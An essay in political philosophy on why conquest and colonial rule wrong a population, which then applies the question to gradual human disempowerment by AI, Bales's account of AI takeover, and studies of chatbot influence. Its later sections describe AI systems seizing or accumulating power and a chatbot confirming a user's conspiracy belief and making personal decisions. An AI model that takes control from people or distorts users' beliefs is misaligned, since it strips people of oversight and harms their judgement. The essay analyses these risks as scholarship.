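Lazar (2013), in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, makes the problem for individualists more precise. Real wars always kill many people who bear little or no blame, such as civilians near the fighting. In ordinary life we may kill such people, if at all, only to protect vital interests, such as not being killed, tortured or raped. A person's interest in keeping her own government isn't vital in this sense. So if the same rules govern killing in war and in ordinary life, the islanders may not fight. Lazar thinks an acceptable theory should let them fight, and suspects that something besides the interests of individuals is at stake.

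Lazar argues that losing the vote isn't a vital harm by imagining a driver who has an accident outside your house and blocks your way to the polling station. You may not injure her to clear the road, even if by bad luck the same thing happens at every election. This is convincing about the driver, but she isn't trying to govern you. If having foreign rulers is worse than missing elections, the example leaves out whatever makes it worse.

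Someone who agrees with Lazar about the driver can still doubt that every invasion justifies a war. McMahan (2013), in *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, discusses Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. About 1,800 people lived there, and McMahan thinks Argentine rule would probably have changed their daily lives little. Britain's war to recover the islands killed about 650 Argentine combatants and wounded 1,100 more. McMahan thinks it is a serious question whether these casualties were proportionate, and he is sure that killing 100,000 would not have been.

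### Threats against people who resist

An individualist may reply that the invasion only looks bloodless, because the soldiers will kill anyone who fights them. They are like a mugger who says "your money or your life". We may not kill a pickpocket over ten dollars, but the mugger also threatens the victim's life. McMahan once thought this might make it permissible to kill the mugger immediately, since the victim shouldn't have to risk her life by trying something gentler first. He now thinks he was probably wrong, because killing the mugger seems disproportionate if it is reasonably certain that he will take the ten dollars and leave.

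Lazar accepts that the islanders could probably fight an invader who threatened to shoot anyone who resisted in any way. He is more interested in an invader whose soldiers will shoot only to defend themselves. Suppose a man is insulting a woman, and she knows that if she tries to shoot him, he will shoot back. She can't justify shooting him by pointing out that he would then endanger her life. Similarly, the soldiers will endanger the islanders' lives only if the islanders attack first. This danger can help justify the attack only if we assume the attack is already justified.

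The islanders might avoid the circle by resisting in stages. They could form a human chain around their parliament, and if the soldiers attacked the people in the chain, others could defend them with guns. Perhaps, then, they could use the guns without waiting for the attack. Lazar objects that the same reasoning would let you kill someone for pinching you. You could pinch him back, he would punch you, you would hit him harder, and so on until your life was in danger. He also suspects that people who rely on this reasoning ought to take the peaceful steps first, not just imagine them.

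Lazar is right that the conditional threat can't justify the islanders' first shot by itself. But the human chain shows how unusual his self-defensive invader is. Soldiers who used force only to save their own lives could sit in the ministries, but they couldn't collect taxes from people who refused to pay or remove judges who refused to leave. To govern the island, the invader must be willing to use force against people who aren't attacking anyone. Every government does this, including the one the islanders elected. So the invader's threats are worse than those of an ordinary police force only if it has no right to govern, and we still have to explain why it has none.

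### Adding up a million losses

Perhaps the islanders are permitted to fight because so many of them lose something. McMahan thinks numbers matter, but he doesn't think we can just add up the losses. Suppose someone maliciously causes a faint pain to each of a thousand people, and we can stop him only by killing him. McMahan thinks killing him would be wrong, even if the number of victims were vast. It would be different if, as with Parfit's torturers, many such contributions together put each victim in agony and we could stop them all. So a soldier who contributes slightly to each islander's loss may be liable to be killed, but only if each islander's total loss is fairly serious.

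McMahan also allows a killing to be justified partly by the victim's liability and partly as the lesser evil. Suppose that being killed is a harm of 100 units, and that a frightened conscript who knows little about the invasion has made himself liable to 40. The islanders could justify the other 60 only by showing that killing him is a lesser evil than letting the invasion succeed. They would have to justify 3,000 units of harm in this way if they could win by killing 50 such conscripts, and 300,000 if they had to kill 5,000. At some point foreign rule will no longer be the greater evil. McMahan concludes that people may fight some invasions of this kind but not others.

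Lazar's main objection is that adding up political interests gives large countries a stronger right of defence than small ones. In a territorial dispute between India, with 1.2 billion people, and Pakistan, with 200 million, India would be allowed to kill more people over the same land. One could reply that each extra citizen matters less as a country grows. But then each person's interest would count for less just because she had more compatriots, which Lazar regards as a move away from individualism.

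This seems less decisive than he thinks. If both countries were facing massacres, we wouldn't find it strange to allow more unintended deaths to save six times as many lives. It is strange in a dispute over land, but individualists can explain this by pointing out that a rule that let big countries kill more would probably encourage them to start disputes with small neighbours.

An individualist can also point to the effects of resistance beyond the island. Lazar and McMahan both accept that there would be more such invasions if no state ever resisted them. Lazar objects that the later invasions might also be bloodless, and so threaten only the same lesser interests. McMahan says he knows of no evidence that Britain's victory in the Falklands has deterred anybody. But a country can rarely be sure that an invader wants only political control, or that it won't want more after an easy success,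 so fighting may well protect lives in the long run.

This leaves open what would be bad about an invader that really wanted only to govern. Lazar, in *The Moral Importance of Winning*, observes that the best way to save lives against such an enemy is to give in to its demands, so we can justify fighting only by explaining why political independence matters so much. He thinks the explanation may involve goods that belong to groups, or that are valuable without being good for anybody, but warns that people have used such goods to excuse some of history's worst atrocities.

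Rodin (2013), in *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, is more sceptical about these goods. The British chocolate company Cadbury had been independent since 1824, and many of its workers loved the distinctive way of life that its Quaker founders had shaped. The American company Kraft took it over in 2010 and soon closed a historic factory, despite having given assurances that it wouldn't. It occurred to no one that the workers could defend Cadbury's independence with guns. Rodin asks why, if a valuable common life justifies war for a state, it justifies no violence at all for a company.

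This is a problem for anyone who thinks the value of a community explains the right to fight, but less of a problem for someone who starts with the islanders' relation to the government. A worker who dislikes Kraft can quit without having to move away, and Kraft can't imprison people for breaking its rules. The governor can imprison the islanders, including those who never wanted anything to do with him.

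Even if Rodin is right that the islanders may not kill to keep their independence, the invader may still be wronging them. We may not kill a thief to protect our savings, but he wrongs us by taking them. To explain why conquest is wrong, we need only show that the invader had no right to take over, which is easier than showing that the islanders may kill conscripts to stop it.

### One vote in a million

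The simplest individualist explanation is that each islander loses some control over how the country is run, but this loss is tiny. Suppose Rosa votes in an election where everyone else chooses between two parties at random. Her vote decides the result only if the others divide exactly equally. The chance of this is one half with two other voters and about 25% with ten. For a large even number N of other voters, it is close to √(2/(πN)), which is about 0.08% when N is a million. If the island votes every four years, Rosa can expect to decide an election about once every 5,000 years.

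Even this assumes that the others are evenly divided on average. If each were 51% likely to vote for the same party, the chance of a tie would be almost zero.

People also don't usually have a complaint when they lose this kind of influence. If the island's electorate grew to four million because Rosa's neighbours had children, her chance of deciding an election would fall by half, to 0.04%. She would lose half as much control as the invader takes from her, but nobody would consider this half as bad as being conquered.

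Rosa's small chance of casting the deciding vote may still give her a good reason to vote, because that vote would affect a million people. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with the colonial government if the islanders are better off under it than under the party she might have helped to elect. Rosa could also campaign or stand for office, but few islanders ever changed much by doing so.

A value collectivist has an obvious explanation. The islanders together used to decide who governed them, and now they don't. If Rosa and every other islander each had almost no control, but the islanders as a people had a great deal, then perhaps the people as a whole has lost that control.

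### Being ruled by people one doesn't rule

Rosa may have a complaint that doesn't depend on how much influence she had. Suppose the island's officials count only a random tenth of the ballots to save money. Her chance of deciding the election falls from 0.08% to about 0.025%. In the next election, they count every ballot except those of left-handed people. A left-handed voter loses only slightly more influence than she did the first time, but she has a much stronger complaint, because the officials are treating her opinion as less important than other people's.

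On this view, each islander loses equal standing. Before the invasion, Rosa and her neighbours had to obey laws that they had all helped to make. Now voters in the larger country choose the government that appoints her governor, and she has no similar say over them. This wrongs Rosa and every other islander, but we can explain it without supposing that the islanders as a group matter in themselves.

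Some philosophers would say instead that the islanders are no longer free. Philip Pettit, a leading defender of this view, holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them as they please, a power he calls domination. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any time. In the same way, the governor could close the newspapers tomorrow, however unlikely that is, so Rosa depends on his continued kindness.

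Domination explains only part of what is wrong with conquest. The larger country could sign a treaty that limits the governor's powers and lets any islander challenge him in an independent court. The islanders would then be less at his mercy, but they still wouldn't govern themselves. A million fellow citizens could also dominate Rosa. If self-government protects her from domination, it is partly because she has the same share in it as they do, so this explanation depends partly on equal standing.

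Litalien (2020), in *Group Agency, Interference and Domination*, argues that some groups are agents and can therefore be dominated, meaning that they can be in another's power, and uses the example of Indigenous peoples in Canada. An Indigenous council's decisions about fishing might be valid only if a distant minister doesn't cancel them. Even if the minister never does, the council may stop making long-term plans. Litalien thinks that dominating a group is a serious moral problem because it harms the members' agency. An individualist can accept this, since the people on the council have become less able to do things together.

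Neither equal standing nor freedom from domination seems to explain what is wrong with ending the islanders' self-government if the larger country makes them full citizens. Suppose it has 99 million voters of its own and gives the islanders the same vote as everyone else. Rosa's chance of deciding an election is then about 0.008%, the same as anybody's, and the same constitution protects her. But the islanders cast only 1% of the votes, and they may still feel that they have lost their country. If they all want small village schools and the mainlanders want large ones, the island will have large ones.

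### Living under laws that reflect one's judgement

Anna Stilz offers an explanation that fits this case better, most fully in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019). She thinks people have an interest in seeing their own judgements and priorities reflected in the institutions that govern them. Governments force us to do things, but if we share the aims behind their laws and recognise the institutions as partly our own, we can obey without feeling that an alien power is pushing us around.

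Rosa can have this interest without casting a deciding vote. Suppose she and most of her neighbours think village schools are worth the extra taxes, so their parliament keeps the schools open. Her own vote made no difference, but the schools are open because people like her, deciding together, thought they should be. If a governor had kept them open on an inspector's recommendation, her children would benefit just as much, but she would have less reason to think of the policy as something she had taken part in.

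No government can reflect everyone's judgement about everything. The islanders who wanted large schools, for example, were outvoted when the island governed itself. Stilz answers that people who lose a vote may still endorse the institutions that made the decision, and may want to keep making decisions with the people who outvoted them. A minority that persistently can't endorse the institutions may have a claim to more autonomy. Most islanders would be in this position after the annexation, because they never wanted to make decisions about schools with the mainlanders.

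This seems to be the most promising individualist account of the annexation. The interest belongs to individuals, but it concerns something they do together. Although no islander could have a right to self-government alone, the islanders can have it jointly. But the account makes the wrong of conquest depend on what people think. If half the islanders felt as much at home in the larger country, only the other half would have this complaint.

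### A people's own right

Altman and Wellman (2009), in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, give more weight to group autonomy. They hold that a state has a right to self-determination if it adequately protects the human rights of its own people and respects those of everyone else. They think this right belongs to the group and can't be reduced to the separate rights of each citizen. One of their reasons is that a single citizen has hardly any influence over a modern state, so losing her vote barely affects her control over her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that a nation's right to self-determination isn't reducible to its members' rights to run their own lives.

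On this account, the larger country wrongs the islanders even if it gives them all a vote. They had a state that did its job properly, and the larger country had no right to take it over, even if it could do the job slightly better. Similarly, we think a richer and wiser couple may not take their neighbours' daughter if her parents are bringing her up reasonably well.

Altman and Wellman think one can accept this without being a value collectivist, although it sounds collectivist. In their view, people who maintain a decent state together have achieved something, and an outsider who overrides their decisions fails to show them the respect they have earned. The group has the right to govern itself, but the reason to respect that right comes from its members. A full value collectivist would add that the islanders as a group have a complaint beyond any they have as individuals.

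The additional claim would be useful if it explained something that Altman and Wellman can't. It might explain why the islanders may keep their republic even if the larger country is better in every way, which Lazar thinks any plausible defence of national independence must allow. But if a people mattered only because it was valuable, the less valuable people would apparently have to give way. Collectivists can avoid this conclusion by saying that a people, like an individual person, has standing and can't be replaced. Altman and Wellman can avoid it more easily, because the islanders have earned respect by governing themselves decently, even if someone else could govern them better.

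All these views have to say which groups are entitled to govern themselves. McMahan complains that we often apply a double standard. We deny that most stateless groups may fight for full independence, but think that a state may fight to prevent any reduction in its own, even if it would still have far more self-government than those groups. If the island has a fishing district with its own dialect, the district may have the same complaint about the island's parliament as the island has about the larger country. Altman and Wellman can reply that a district may leave only if both it and the rest of the island could then protect people's rights adequately. This limit is sensible, but it would still allow secession in more cases than most governments would accept.

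### What made colonial rule wrong?

Most colonial governments killed, robbed and humiliated the people they ruled, so we rarely need a subtle theory to condemn them. The example of the well-governed island lets us ask whether colonial rule would have been wrong without these crimes.

Ypi (2013), in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that ending a people's self-government would be wrong even if nobody were otherwise harmed, because colonialism creates and maintains a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. This explanation doesn't assume that the island belonged to a particular nation, or that its culture was worth preserving. It depends on how the two sides come to live under common rules and how they go on making them. If a stranger moves into your flat, repairs the boiler and draws up a fair cleaning rota, you still have a complaint,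 because you had no part in deciding whether to live with him or on what terms. The islanders have the same kind of complaint, however good the governor's hospitals are.

Valentini (2015), in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, doubts that an individualist can see this as a distinctive wrong. Equal terms of cooperation could hold between individuals or between political communities. If they hold between individuals, the islanders' complaint about the governor looks much like the one they would have about a local dictator, who also denies them an equal say. The larger country could answer it by giving every islander a vote. If we think the larger country would still be treating the islanders as a colony, we seem to think it owes equal terms to their community and not only to each of them. The distinctive wrong of colonialism would then depend on the moral standing of groups.

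An individualist could accept that the wrong isn't distinctive. Colonialism is no less bad if local dictators do the same wrong, just as a murder is no less bad if the murderer is a neighbour rather than a foreigner. But I think an individualist can also point to a difference. The dictator takes over an association to which the islanders already belong, while the larger country forces them into a new one. It ends something they were doing together and makes them do something else with other people. That can wrong them even if they all get a vote in the new association.

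Nobody asks newborn babies whether they want to join a state, but they have to grow up under some government, and they have no earlier arrangement for it to replace. Rosa, by contrast, was already making laws with her neighbours when the troops landed.

### A popular governor

Suppose 80% of the islanders approve of the governor and want him to stay. His rule is still wrong on both views. The islanders lack equal standing, because mainland voters can change the government that appoints him and the islanders can't. They are also dominated, because they have no way to dismiss him if he becomes cruel. But if conquest were wrong only because individuals lose control, the islanders would have almost nothing to complain about.

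Stilz's view is more favourable to him. If the islanders have free newspapers and have seriously considered the alternatives, their approval suggests that his government reflects their judgement. Their approval is much weaker evidence of this if they approve only because they have never known anything else, or because he controls what they read. It also seems to matter whether he would change his policies if they changed their minds. If not, his laws may match their judgement only by luck.

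Altman and Wellman distinguish between approving of a government and choosing it. They think a people may choose to live under an undemocratic government, and presumably it could choose a foreign one. If the islanders had freely voted to invite the governor, he would be exercising their right of self-determination with their permission. But nobody asked them, so he doesn't have that permission, however popular he is. Ypi's argument leads to a similar conclusion, although she would also ask whether the islanders had negotiated as equals and could later ask for different terms.

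These objections no longer apply if we change the case so that the islanders hold a free vote every ten years on whether to keep the governor, and the troops will leave if he loses. So far he has always won. He is then more like a foreign manager whom the islanders have hired, and he no longer seems to be wronging them. A value collectivist could insist that the people of the island, as a group, is worse off without a government of its own, even though its members prefer this arrangement and can end it. But the islanders seem to keep their self-government and to exercise it when they vote.

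There would still be something wrong with what happened on the first morning even if every islander would have agreed to the governor's rule if asked. Someone who takes your boat without permission wrongs you, though perhaps only slightly, even if you would gladly have lent it to him. The larger country similarly owed it to Rosa and her neighbours to ask first.

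## What would a population lose if AI systems displaced people from running society?

The larger country had to send troops to take over the island's government, but a population could also lose control of its affairs by handing one task after another to AI systems. Suppose the islanders still have their republic, and Rosa works in its tax office. At first, AI systems help her check tax returns. A few years later they check all the returns, and she moves to a smaller office to answer complaints. Much the same happens in the banks, the newspapers, the police and the army. The islanders still vote every four years, and nobody has taken anything from them by force.

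Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that changes like these could eventually leave people unable to influence what happens to them, even if each AI system does what its users ask. They think people could lose just as much this way as in the sudden takeover that most warnings about AI describe, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people and seize power.

### Why institutions serve people

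Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want. They accept many exceptions and don't claim that these systems are just. They argue that two things keep the systems this way. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that the systems can't function without human work and thought. They think we easily overlook this dependence because nobody has lived in a society without it.

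A woman who buys a coffee on her way to work benefits from the labour of farmers, sailors and baristas who have never thought about her. They serve her because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody needs her work too. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, payments for labour have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

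States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of what happens when this dependence weakens.

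Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of the island's public revenue. If a tenth of the workers emigrate or stop work in protest, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If AI-run companies later pay nearly all the taxes and wages provide only 5% of revenue, the same protest costs the government 0.5% of its revenue.

Culture, including songs, recipes and religions, has so far spread only through people. This limited the damage a belief could do. People often pass on beliefs and habits that are bad for them, but a belief that ruined every community that held it would eventually have run out of believers.

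### When institutions no longer need people

The third claim is that if these systems depend less on people, people will have less influence over them, and the systems may stop producing what people want. For centuries, workers replaced by machines have found other things to do, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. If AI systems can make that decision and most others better than people can, people may have no other kind of work to move into.

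They also claim that AI systems may follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. A newspaper may already earn more by angering its readers than by informing them. An editor who dislikes this can refuse to do it, and she can write only so many headlines anyway. An AI system could test thousands of headlines a day and keep the ones that made readers angriest, without any wish to harm them.

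People might let all this happen because each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines company directors who try to overrule their AI systems and see the share price plummet because the systems had a much better strategy. A government may fear that an enemy with an automated army will defeat its human one. People may also stop training for professions that they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer people who could do the work if the machines did it badly.

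The result might not look like a disaster, because people could grow richer while losing control of most of the economy. Suppose the island's economy produces 100 units a year, and people decide how to spend 90 of them. Decades later it produces 10,000 units, and people decide how to spend 450. They are five times as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 4.5%, and most of the rest goes on computers and the power stations that run them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute disempowerment if AI-run companies then outbid people for land and energy, so that people could no longer afford food or heating.

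Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists produce remarkable work, with better tools and a wider audience than their ancestors had, but their cultures have little influence within the states around them. Human culture as a whole could similarly become livelier than ever while having less and less effect on what happens.

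### Could people change course?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that when people lose influence in one part of society, using another part to get it back may make things worse. Suppose many islanders lose their jobs, and parliament taxes AI-run companies to give everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but people who used to fund the government now depend on it for money. The companies can still spend part of their profits on advertising and on lobbying parliament. If parliament also regulates AI-made entertainment to protect the island's culture, it gains power over what citizens see and hear.

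The last of their six claims is that people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and that this loss could be effectively irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI isn't enough. If the islanders can't run their hospitals without AI systems but can still replace the systems or change their instructions, they haven't lost control of the hospitals.

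Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though people have seldom responded to new technology so passively. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise against it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major conflict before anyone has built it, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

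This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. Part of their answer is that the same changes would weaken people's means of resistance. A general strike, for example, is a serious threat only to employers who need workers. But if the islanders object while their employers and army still need them, they can resist as effectively as people ever could. The argument therefore explains why late opposition would fail better than it explains why there would be no early opposition.

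### Three ways to lose power

The claim that humanity might lose power can mean different things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He writes mainly about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions also help in thinking about a gradual loss.

In Bales's sense, to be dominated is to be under someone's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach has power over her players, but they consent to it and she uses it to help them, so she doesn't dominate them. AI systems might dominate the islanders much as the foreign governor did.

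Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance by finding food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the overall shape of civilisation. Bales imagines people keeping control of most of the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy's resources to build a vast civilisation of their own. People might live very well, but they would have a say in almost nothing that happened. Relative disempowerment is much like this case, whereas absolute disempowerment also involves incapacitation.

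Bales argues that AI systems would have a reason to control people only if they were capable enough to do it but still had something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Far more capable systems might have no such reason. That possibility doesn't answer the worry raised by Kulveit and colleagues, which is about a situation in which nobody needs people's labour. There would then be less reason to control people, but also less reason to provide for them.

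Bales thinks the most radical losses are most likely if some AI systems have goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, and he considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. He also mentions, but leaves for others to examine, the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together cause losses that none of them aimed at, just as locusts can strip a field although each eats very little. One AI-run company that buys a hectare of the island for its computers harms hardly anyone, but ten thousand such companies might leave nowhere to grow food.

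### Is everyone powerless already?

An individualist may doubt that a shift in collective power has to hurt anyone. Rosa already couldn't stop the other islanders if they all decided to rob or kill her. She doesn't worry about this, because the law protects her and other people enforce it. If AI systems became more powerful than all human beings together, her position might be much the same as long as the law still protected her.

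She wouldn't need useful skills either. Retired people live on pensions, savings and investments. And when the industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off.

The objection is right that we can't infer how Rosa will fare from humanity's share of power alone. But it depends on the law continuing to work as it does now, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. People now write, interpret and enforce the law. If a government ordered the police to seize every pensioner's house, many officers would think of their own parents and some would refuse, whereas automated police might not. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation would also lose less by taking away their rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI systems draft and interpret laws, the laws may become too complicated for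 people to use without AI help.

So Rosa's present weakness may be a poor guide to her position if AI systems displaced people. She is weak compared with everyone else combined, but each of them is as weak as she is and needs the same laws. It isn't clear that AI systems, or the few people who controlled them, would need those laws.

The reply doesn't show that legal protection would end. The law protects people who are too ill to work, even though the state gains little from them, because other people care what happens to them. The people in control of AI systems might care about everyone else in the same way, or engineers might design the systems to obey the law reliably. Rosa could then be perfectly safe, but her safety would depend on someone's goodwill or on good engineering, and she and her neighbours would have fewer ways to insist on protection.

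Property might also protect people less than it protects pensioners now. Suppose people own 90% of the island's capital and earn 3% a year on it, while AI systems that effectively own themselves hold the other 10% and earn 10% a year. If both groups reinvest all their returns, people will be more than four times as rich after fifty years, but their share of the capital will have fallen to about 25%. They could avoid this by letting equally capable AI systems manage their investments, but that would leave even more decisions to AI.

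### What studies have found so far

Evidence about how people use AI is easier to collect than evidence about whether institutions still need people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used AI models to look for conversations in which Claude might give someone false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over important personal decisions.

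Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was following him. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

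Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In about one in 5,600, the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, typically making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users chose to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm became more common during that year, but the researchers couldn't tell why. People may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have been giving ratings. Users approved of these conversations more often than of others, which suggests that many people like having a chatbot decide for them, at least at the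 time.

The study covers one company's chatbot, and the researchers saw single conversations but not the rest of users' lives. A man who asks Claude whether to leave his wife may talk to his sister before he does anything. The AI models' ratings were nearly always within one severity level of human ratings, which is close enough to show a broad pattern but not to measure rare events precisely.

We would learn little about Kulveit and colleagues' argument even from perfect measurements of this kind. The islanders could let chatbots write all their love letters and still control their parliament, or make every personal decision themselves while parliament no longer decided anything. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that personal and collective control may be connected. Before AI systems replace workers, workers who use AI may replace those who don't. If the workers who use AI have stopped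 exercising their own judgement, more of society's work will reflect values that nobody in particular holds.

Experiments on writing examine something closer to a collective loss. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a message to a boss about taking leave. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o, an American AI model, as they typed. It often suggested pizza or sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival. The suggestions made up about 53% of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'. They also led the Indians to write more like Americans, even when describing their own food and festivals.

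AI can move people's writing away from Western habits as well as towards them. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor, each in their own language. They wrote one without help, and for the others they could start from a blunt AI draft or from an indirect and apologetic one. Without help, the Japanese apologised more and made politer requests. Both groups moved towards the style of whichever draft they had. The Japanese moved furthest when the draft was blunt, and the Americans when it was apologetic.

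Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most in style, so the experiment shows that a draft can change how people write, but not how much an ordinary draft would change their writing. They also found that AI models wrote more indirectly when instructed in Japanese, so an AI assistant needn't push everyone towards the same way of writing.

People may also lose variety within a single culture. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) and *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) discuss earlier research suggesting that AI help can improve what each person writes while making different people's writing more alike. Suppose forty islanders use the same assistant to write songs for the harvest festival. Each song is better than its writer could have written alone, and each writer is pleased with it. But the evening is duller for everyone because thirty of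 the songs are about the same sunset.

These studies measure what people write while seeing a suggestion. They don't show whether people keep writing that way without it, whether a whole culture changes over twenty years, or whether people are losing the ability to change their culture when they dislike where it is going.

One episode from 2023 is a little closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like an emotional, defensive character who called herself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with her, newspapers wrote about her, and some of this text became training material for later AI models. Models from other companies will now behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. So a piece of culture that began with a machine now survives partly because machines can easily reproduce it. But it did little harm, and it was people who made Sydney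 famous.

The most relevant figure on work in *Gradual Disempowerment* is labour's share of American output, which has been steady. We would expect this share to fall if AI were displacing people from the economy as a whole. But it is a crude measure, because people might keep earning wages while AI systems made more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex new laws are, since people will find it harder to control a government whose laws they can't understand.

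### Whose losses would these be?

Some of these losses could happen to Rosa alone, others are losses of shared goods, and a few sound like losses to a group as a single entity. The table classifies the losses by how people usually describe them, which leaves open whether a group's loss is just the losses of its members.

| Possible loss | Kind of loss |
|---|---|
| Wages, and perhaps food and housing | Personal |
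| Accurate beliefs and one's own judgement about how to live | Personal |
| Protection by the law | Personal, though it depends on shared institutions |
| Freedom from domination | Personal, and perhaps also the group's |
| The power to strike or protest effectively | Shared |
| Elections that really decide how a country is run | Shared |
| Variety in songs, stories and ways of writing | Shared |
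| A people's distinctive way of communicating | Shared, or the group's |
| Humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation | The group's |

The last loss, of humanity's influence over civilisation, can happen without the others. On Bales's definition, humanity still has this influence if a single dictator makes all the important decisions, because the dictator is human. Suppose such a dictator rules the whole world and then hands over to AI systems, which go on giving exactly the same orders. Rosa had no say before and has none now, and the same is true of everyone except the dictator. Humanity has lost its influence over civilisation, even though the dictator is the only person who has lost any.

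## Does the verdict on AI-driven disempowerment depend on groups mattering in themselves?

If a world dictator hands power to AI systems that keep giving the same orders, humanity loses its influence, but the dictator is the only person who loses any. A value collectivist may find this terrible, while a value individualist may hardly mind. But value individualists disagree about what matters in a person's life, so they can also disagree about AI, and someone who worries about losing control of society need not be a collectivist.

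Some individualists want to maximise total welfare, the sum of how well each life goes. Others think that people have rights and an equal standing that no gain in total welfare can outweigh. Still others add that people have an interest in deciding and doing things together, as when they run a restaurant with friends or govern an island with their neighbours. A value collectivist can accept any of this, but thinks that some groups also matter in themselves.

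The table gives each view's verdict on four ways in which people might lose control.

| What happens | Summed welfare | Rights and equal standing | Interests in acting together | Value collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is comfortable but nobody governs | Good, if the comfort will last | Wrong, unless people can overrule the AI systems | A loss to people who valued governing together | Also a loss to the people as a group |
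| One people loses its influence while total welfare rises | An improvement | Wrong, if others have a say that its members lack | A loss, even if its members have equal votes | Also a wrong to that people |
| Each person freely delegates until control is gone | Depends on the total cost | No single step is wrong, but later generations may have a complaint | A loss, unless people chose it together | A loss, unless the people as a group chose it |
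| AI systems with welfare of their own replace human beings | An improvement, if the AI systems' total welfare is higher | Depends on whether anyone is forced out, and AI persons would have claims too | A loss to the last generations, unless AI systems carry on their work | A loss, unless the group can survive with AI members |

The largest disagreement is between the first view and the other three, and the first three are all forms of value individualism. So whether we should worry about these cases depends less on whether groups matter in themselves than on whether anything besides total welfare matters to individuals.

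### Comfortable, with nobody in charge

Suppose AI systems run the island so well that everybody is healthy, well fed and free to spend their days as they like. Elections no longer decide anything, and no official or company controls the systems. The 80,000 Hours guide to Kulveit and colleagues' argument says some futures like this could look like a utopia. A comment on the forum post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls human disempowerment "okay as long as it is replaced by a better and smarter system".

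Someone who adds up welfare should agree, provided the comfort will last. Suppose an islander's life is worth 70 units a year under her own parliament and 80 under the AI systems, but each year there is a 1% chance that the systems will permanently stop looking after people, after which her life is worth 0. Over fifty years she can expect about 3,500 units under the parliament and about 3,130 under the systems. If the annual risk is only 0.1%, she can expect about 3,900 under the systems. So if we are unsure about the risk, even someone who only adds up welfare has a reason to keep the parliament, though only as insurance.

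The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we shouldn't want this even if the AI were certain to treat us well. He relies on Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will. Sparrow argues that such power is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it, in response to the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only in our interests. A government has to listen to its citizens' reasons, and they must be able to stop it if its reasons don't convince them. Nobody could stop a superintelligent AI, so we would live well only because it wanted us to. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the same standard to a perfectly benevolent AI governor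 and concludes that citizens would still be dominated if they couldn't effectively contest its decisions.

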